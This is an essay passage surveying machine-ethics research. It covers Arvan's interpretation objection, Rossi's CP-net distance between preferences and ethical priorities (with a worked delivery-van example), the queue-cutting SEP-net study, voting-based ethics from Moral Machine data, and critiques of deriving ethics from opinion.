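Marcus Arvan, a philosopher at the University of Tampa, raises an objection to machine ethics in general that applies to much of this plan. In *Mental Time-Travel, Semantic Flexibility, and A.I. Ethics*, he argues that a machine must interpret any moral principle before acting on it, and that all the usual ways of settling the interpretation go wrong.

If programmers give words such as "harm" a strict meaning, the machine will behave in ways that most people find inhuman. Arvan illustrates this with the film *I, Robot*, in which a robot saves a detective from a car crash and leaves a child to die because the child had a slightly lower chance of survival. He thinks a better principle would not solve the problem, because people do not understand moral words strictly. If the meaning is flexible, the machine may find loopholes, as the film's central computer does when it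 decides that protecting humanity requires enslaving it. If the machine learns the meaning from human behaviour, it may also learn our failings and act on them more effectively than we can.

Greene and colleagues accept that rules can be rigid, and they respond with priorities, learning and equity. Priorities do not answer Arvan's objection, because they determine which rule gives way but not what the rules mean. A robot can correctly rank helping the patient above respecting her privacy and still have a poor idea of what would help her. Learning might improve that idea, and Kumar's technical abstract includes plans to learn ethical principles and predict violations, but this raises Arvan's worry about learning from people. Hard constraints could limit the damage from bad lessons, but they would require some strict definitions. Equity comes closest to answering the objection, but Greene and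 colleagues know least about how to build it.

Arvan himself proposes that machines settle meanings as he thinks people do, by imagining possible pasts and futures and renegotiating their interpretations with one another. This is very different from constraint solving. But his objection is strongest for a machine that has to apply words like "harm" in any situation. In a narrow setting, a designer may be able to give a rule a precise meaning that works well enough, such as a minimum distance between a car and a cyclist.

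In her slides, Rossi names self-driving cars and crowd-sourced navigation as the project's test scenarios, and calls for principles "close to implementation level, rather than philosophical" that manufacturers could adopt. Where a central system controls many cars, she favours game theory over voting theory, presumably because drivers and cars respond to one another's choices. She also pairs utilitarianism with optimisation, deontology with hard constraints, and virtue ethics with pattern matching. Optimisation and hard constraints were already part of her work, but pattern matching belongs more to machine learning, so her scheme required at least one technique from outside the research on constraints and preferences she was known for.

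## Later studies of moral judgement and preferences

Greene and colleagues proposed combining ethical principles with preferences but did not define an operation for doing so. Between 2016 and 2024, Rossi and several groups of collaborators made parts of the plan precise enough to test. They defined a distance between a person's preferences and a set of ethical priorities, and they collected data on when people think it acceptable to break a rule. Ordinary CP-nets were enough to define the distance, but the researchers had to extend them to represent the data on rule-breaking.

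### Ethics as a second ranking

In *Moral Preferences*, a talk she gave several times in 2016, Rossi started from the point that rational preferences need not be moral. A butler robot should prepare dinner, but not cook the cat if the fridge is empty. The usual tests of rationality would not rule this out, because they require only that preferences be consistent with one another, and a robot could consistently rank a cooked cat above no dinner.

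She then described an ethical theory as a function that takes a context and returns a partial order over the possible actions, which she thought was "not that different from what preferences define". If so, a CP-net can represent an ethical theory as well as preferences. She suggested writing one CP-net for morality and another for preferences, then merging them so that preferences decided only where they were consistent with the moral ranking.

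The talk also drew on the economist Amartya Sen, who argued in 1974 that morality requires judgements about preferences themselves. Someone may prefer driving to cycling, for example, and still think it would be better to prefer cycling. For Sen, a moral code ranks whole preference orderings. In *Modelling Ethical Theories Compactly* (2017), Loreggia, Rossi and Venable proposed doing this by measuring how far a person's CP-net is from a reference "moral CP-net". They also suggested using probabilistic CP-nets, the subject of Rossi's lecture in April 2015, to represent uncertainty about what is moral. But they warned that CP-nets cannot represent every ordering, and that comparing two options may take too long in an emergency.

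### Measuring the distance

Loreggia, Mattei and colleagues (2018), in *On the Distance Between CP-nets*, supplied the measure. Rossi and Venable were the other two authors, and Nicholas Mattei was then Rossi's colleague at IBM. Their definition goes through every pair of outcomes. A pair adds 1 to the total if the two CP-nets rank it in opposite ways, and nothing if they rank it the same way or if neither ranks it. If only one of them ranks it, the pair adds a penalty p, which must be at least 0.5 and less than 1. Dividing by the number of pairs that at least one CP-net ranks gives a distance between 0 and 1:

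distance = (opposite pairs + p × pairs ranked by only one) ÷ pairs ranked by at least one

In the earlier example of the delivery firm, vans can go past the school or take the ring road, and they can drive fast or slowly. The owners prefer the school route because it is shorter, and they always prefer to drive fast. Under the ethical priorities, the ring road is better, and vans should drive slowly past the school but keep up with the fast traffic on the ring road. The two yes-or-no features give four outcomes and six pairs of outcomes, and p is 0.5.

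| Pair of outcomes | Owners prefer | Ethical priorities favour | Adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| School fast, school slow | School fast | School slow | 1 |
| School fast, ring road fast | School fast | Ring road fast | 1 |
| School fast, ring road slow | School fast | Ring road slow | 1 |
| School slow, ring road slow | School slow | Ring road slow | 1 |
| School slow, ring road fast | No ranking | Ring road fast | 0.5 |
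| Ring road fast, ring road slow | Ring road fast | Ring road fast | 0 |

The owners' CP-net does not rank a slow drive past the school against a fast drive on the ring road, because each is better on one feature and the net does not specify which feature matters more. The total is 4.5 out of 6, so the distance is 0.75.

This method soon becomes impractical, since twenty features produce about 550 billion pairs. Loreggia and colleagues therefore devised two approximations that compare the statements in the CP-nets instead of the outcomes. One orders the features, here route and then speed, and gives more weight to earlier ones. The disagreement about the route reverses four pairs, and the one about speed past the school reverses one. That gives a distance of 5/6, or 0.83, slightly above the exact distance.

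They lacked real data, so they tested the approximations on randomly generated CP-nets, 1,000 for each number of features from two to nine. With nine features, computing the exact distance between two CP-nets took about 33 seconds, while the approximations took 27 milliseconds. The researchers also used each approximation to judge which of two CP-nets was closer to a third. The one that uses a feature order was wrong in about 9% of cases, and the other, which works even when the CP-nets share no such order, was wrong in about 13%. These are good results for a fast method, although real preferences and ethical codes may not look much like random CP-nets. *CPMETRIC* (Loreggia, Mattei and colleagues, 2018) also presented a neural network that learns such distances.

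### From a distance to a decision

In *Building Ethically Bounded AI*, Rossi and Mattei (2018) explain how a system could use the distance between a person's preferences and the ethical priorities. If the distance is within a threshold, the system follows the preferences. Otherwise, it works down the person's ranking until it finds a decision that is an acceptable compromise, as defined by a second threshold.

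With a threshold of 0.5, the van owners' preferences are too far from the ethical priorities to be followed. Their favourite outcome, speeding past the school, is ethically the worst. They rank a slow drive past the school and a fast drive on the ring road next. The fast drive on the ring road is ethically the best outcome, so the van takes it, and the owners lose only the shorter route. In later experiments, Rossi and her collaborators found that conforming to ethical priorities did not make decisions much worse by the users' preferences.

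However, a small distance does not guarantee that every decision will be acceptable. Suppose the owners come to prefer the ring road but still want to drive fast everywhere. The distance falls to 0.25, which is below the threshold, so the system follows their preferences. On most days this does no harm, but if the ring road is closed, the van speeds past the school. The distance averages over all outcomes, including those that rarely matter, and counts every reversed pair equally, however serious the wrong. A hard constraint against speeding near schools would prevent this, but then the decision would be ethical because of the constraint, not the distance.

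The procedure also assumes that somebody has already written the ethical CP-net. Rossi and Mattei leave open who should decide what goes into it, and how it should vary between cultures and change over time.

### When people accept breaking a rule

One way to fill in the ethical side is to ask people, as Awad, Levine and colleagues (2022) did for the rule against cutting in line in *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?* Sydney Levine, Joshua Tenenbaum and Max Kleiman-Weiner are cognitive scientists, and Edmond Awad and Iyad Rahwan study how people judge machines. Their four coauthors, Rossi, Mattei, Andrea Loreggia and Kartik Talamadupula, are AI researchers. Neither Joshua Greene nor John Tasioulas took part.

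The researchers recruited 407 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and kept the data from the 301 who passed an attention check. Each participant imagined a queue at a deli, a bathroom or airport security and read about people who wanted to skip it. There were 25 scenarios in all, and participants said whether cutting in was acceptable in each. They also rated how cutting in would affect the people in the queue and the person doing it, and what would happen if everyone in that situation did the same.

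Participants did not apply a simple rule when judging who could skip a queue. *When is it acceptable to break the rules?* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2024), the later journal version, has an appendix of average answers, which appear to be the shares of participants who objected. If so, about 85% would let a customer who had dropped a spoon get a new one without queueing, but only about 21% would let someone order a sandwich. Their answers did not depend only on whether the person wanted the queue's main service. About 89% would let a diabetic who urgently needed sugar go first, although that person wanted to buy something, but only about 31% would do so for a customer with questions about a catering order for the following week.

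The judgements correlated most strongly with answers to "what if everyone did this?" The benefit to the person cutting in had no clear effect. Awad and colleagues conclude that people often follow a rule by fast, automatic thinking and use slower thinking to decide when to override it. In their account, the slower thinking considers both consequences and what everyone could agree to. This adds agreement to the rules and consequences in the 2016 paper's model.

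The study supports the link with agreement better than the account of fast and slow thinking. Half the participants gave their ratings before their judgements and half afterwards, and the order made no detectable difference in any scenario. Awad and colleagues suggest that people had made the evaluations in their heads anyway. But participants might equally have judged by intuition and then given ratings to match. Response times might help distinguish these explanations, but the analysis uses only the answers.

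### What the model had to add

An ordinary CP-net could not represent these results because its variables are features that people have preferences about. Participants in the study were not choosing whether to be in a deli or an airport, and their ratings of how badly cutting in would affect the people waiting were not preferences. Awad and colleagues therefore added scenario variables, which describe the situation, such as the place and the reason for cutting in, and evaluation variables, which hold the ratings. The judgement can depend on both. The researchers call the result an SEP-net, for scenarios, evaluations and preferences.

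The best-performing version of the model in effect takes a vote across the evaluation variables. For each variable, it looks up what most people with similar ratings said, given the same place and reason. The majority becomes the prediction, and the place breaks ties. The model thus uses a voting rule, which Rossi had studied as a way to combine the preferences of several agents, to combine the considerations within one person's judgement.

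This model predicted 78.7% of the judgements correctly. XGBoost, a standard machine learning method, also scored 78.7%, although the journal version's abstract describes the preference-based approach as more accurate than standard machine learning. The other three standard methods scored between 71% and 77%, and the researchers ran all four with default settings. The averages in the appendix imply that always predicting the more common answer for each scenario would be right about 72% of the time, so the participants' own ratings seem to add about seven percentage points.

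The SEP-net's main advantage is that a person can see which considerations led to a prediction. But it needs the participant's ratings as input, and a robot facing a new queue would have to estimate those ratings itself. To apply it to another rule, researchers would also have to work out which evaluations matter.

### Learning ethics from votes

A more direct approach is to let many people vote on what a machine should do. Noothigattu, Gaikwad, Awad, Rahwan and colleagues built such a system for self-driving cars in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2018), which cites the 2016 paper as a forerunner. The data came from Moral Machine, a website where visitors decide whom a car with failed brakes should spare. About 1.3 million people had made 18 million choices between pairs of outcomes on the site.

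The system learns a model of each voter's preferences from features such as the number, age and sex of the possible victims. It then averages these models into one, which it uses to find the outcome that a voting rule would select in a new dilemma. Noothigattu and colleagues tested how much information the averaging loses. The averaged model agreed with a vote among the individual models in 98.2% of cases with two options and 95.1% of cases with ten.

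These figures do not show that the individual models accurately represented the voters' preferences, let alone that the voters were right. Visitors made an average of 14 choices each. In a simulation with artificial voters whose true preferences the researchers knew, 30 choices per voter gave the correct winner 84.3% of the time.

Rossi's CP-net procedure keeps ethics separate from preferences and gives ethics priority, whereas the voting system of Noothigattu and colleagues derives its ethics from people's preferences about dilemmas. They defend this as an approximation for when nobody can specify the correct principles. They hope to add ethical and legal principles later and keep the vote as a fallback, which would make their system more like Rossi's.

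### From what people think to what is right

Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2019), in *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles*, object that no collection of facts about people's opinions can establish what a machine ought to do. An argument from "few people are honest" to "dishonesty is ethical" is invalid, and a larger survey would not make it valid. One could add the premise that machines ought to reflect observed human values, but they reject it because people regularly behave badly. If a society valued the members of a minority less, a car trained on its votes would give them less weight too. Leaving race out of the scenarios avoids that result, but doing so is an ethical choice that does not come from the votes.

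In the 2022 version, Awad and colleagues describe the queue study as descriptive ethics, an account of what people think is right rather than what is right. This is a good defence of the experiment, but it helps less with their larger aim of building machines that override rules when appropriate, because those machines would act on the findings. That aim needs an argument that people's judgements are a good guide, which is plausible for a small social convention like queueing but much less so for racial bias.

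The CP-net distance avoids the invalid inference because it takes the ethical priorities as given instead of deriving them from behaviour. But it does not justify those priorities.

Kim and colleagues instead propose that independently justified principles should set the conditions an action must meet, and that observation should show whether it meets them. One of their principles concerns generalisation and resembles the question about everyone cutting in. If a principle makes the effects of general queue-jumping relevant, the queue data could still be useful, because people's estimates are evidence about those effects. Majority approval would not settle whether cutting in is acceptable.

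### What a ranking leaves out

Even a ranking that everyone accepted might be the wrong basis for ethics. Kim and colleagues point out that "values" can mean either what people want or ethical principles, and that a preference may express only a desire or prejudice. A ranking does not show the reason behind a preference. One driver may avoid the school to protect the children, while another avoids it because of a speed camera. Their CP-nets are identical, so the distance between them is zero, but if the council removes the camera, only the second driver will start driving past the school.

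Rossi's description of an ethical theory as a function from contexts to rankings has the same limitation, because it includes the theory's verdicts but not its reasons. With enough contexts, including streets with and without cameras, the function would distinguish the two drivers. But the designer would have to choose those contexts in advance, and would need to know the reasons to do so.

SEP-nets partly answer the objection, since their evaluation variables can represent considerations such as harm to others or the effect of a general practice. In the 2024 version, Awad and colleagues argue that preference models are therefore not limited to utilitarian ethics. They also acknowledge that their model does not explicitly include values such as fairness or altruism. They could add another layer for these values, but they would first have to define and measure them, and philosophers were already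 working on those problems.

### The approach by 2025

Some later researchers have used the CP-net distance for purposes largely unrelated to morality. *Constrained CP-nets Similarity* (2022), for example, discusses it alongside other ways to compare users' preferences. In machine ethics, *Weighted Assumption Based Argumentation to reason about ethical principles and actions* (Baldi, D'Asaro and colleagues, 2025) describes the work of Rossi's team as one of several earlier attempts to resolve conflicts between principles.

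Baldi and colleagues' own system represents a conflict as a set of opposing arguments. In their example, a patient refuses medicine brought by a care robot. The risk to the patient's health is weighted 7 out of 10, and the strength of the refusal 9. The system slightly favours respecting the refusal, but it also shows the drawbacks of the alternatives, and a human can overrule it. Baldi and colleagues deliberately weight the facts of the case rather than the principles, so nobody has to decide beforehand whether autonomy matters more than well-being. An ethical CP-net would need a ranking of the two actions, or would leave them incomparable and give no advice. So far, they have demonstrated their system only on a constructed dilemma.

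Most AI systems in use today are language models, whose behaviour developers shape mainly through training. This is closer to learning from opinions than to writing a CP-net by hand, but Rossi and Mattei had already called for ways to combine explicit rules with machine learning. A language model could estimate the ratings that an SEP-net needs, just as it could label plans for a constraint solver. A person could then use the SEP-net to see how each rating affected the verdict, and check the estimates one at a time.
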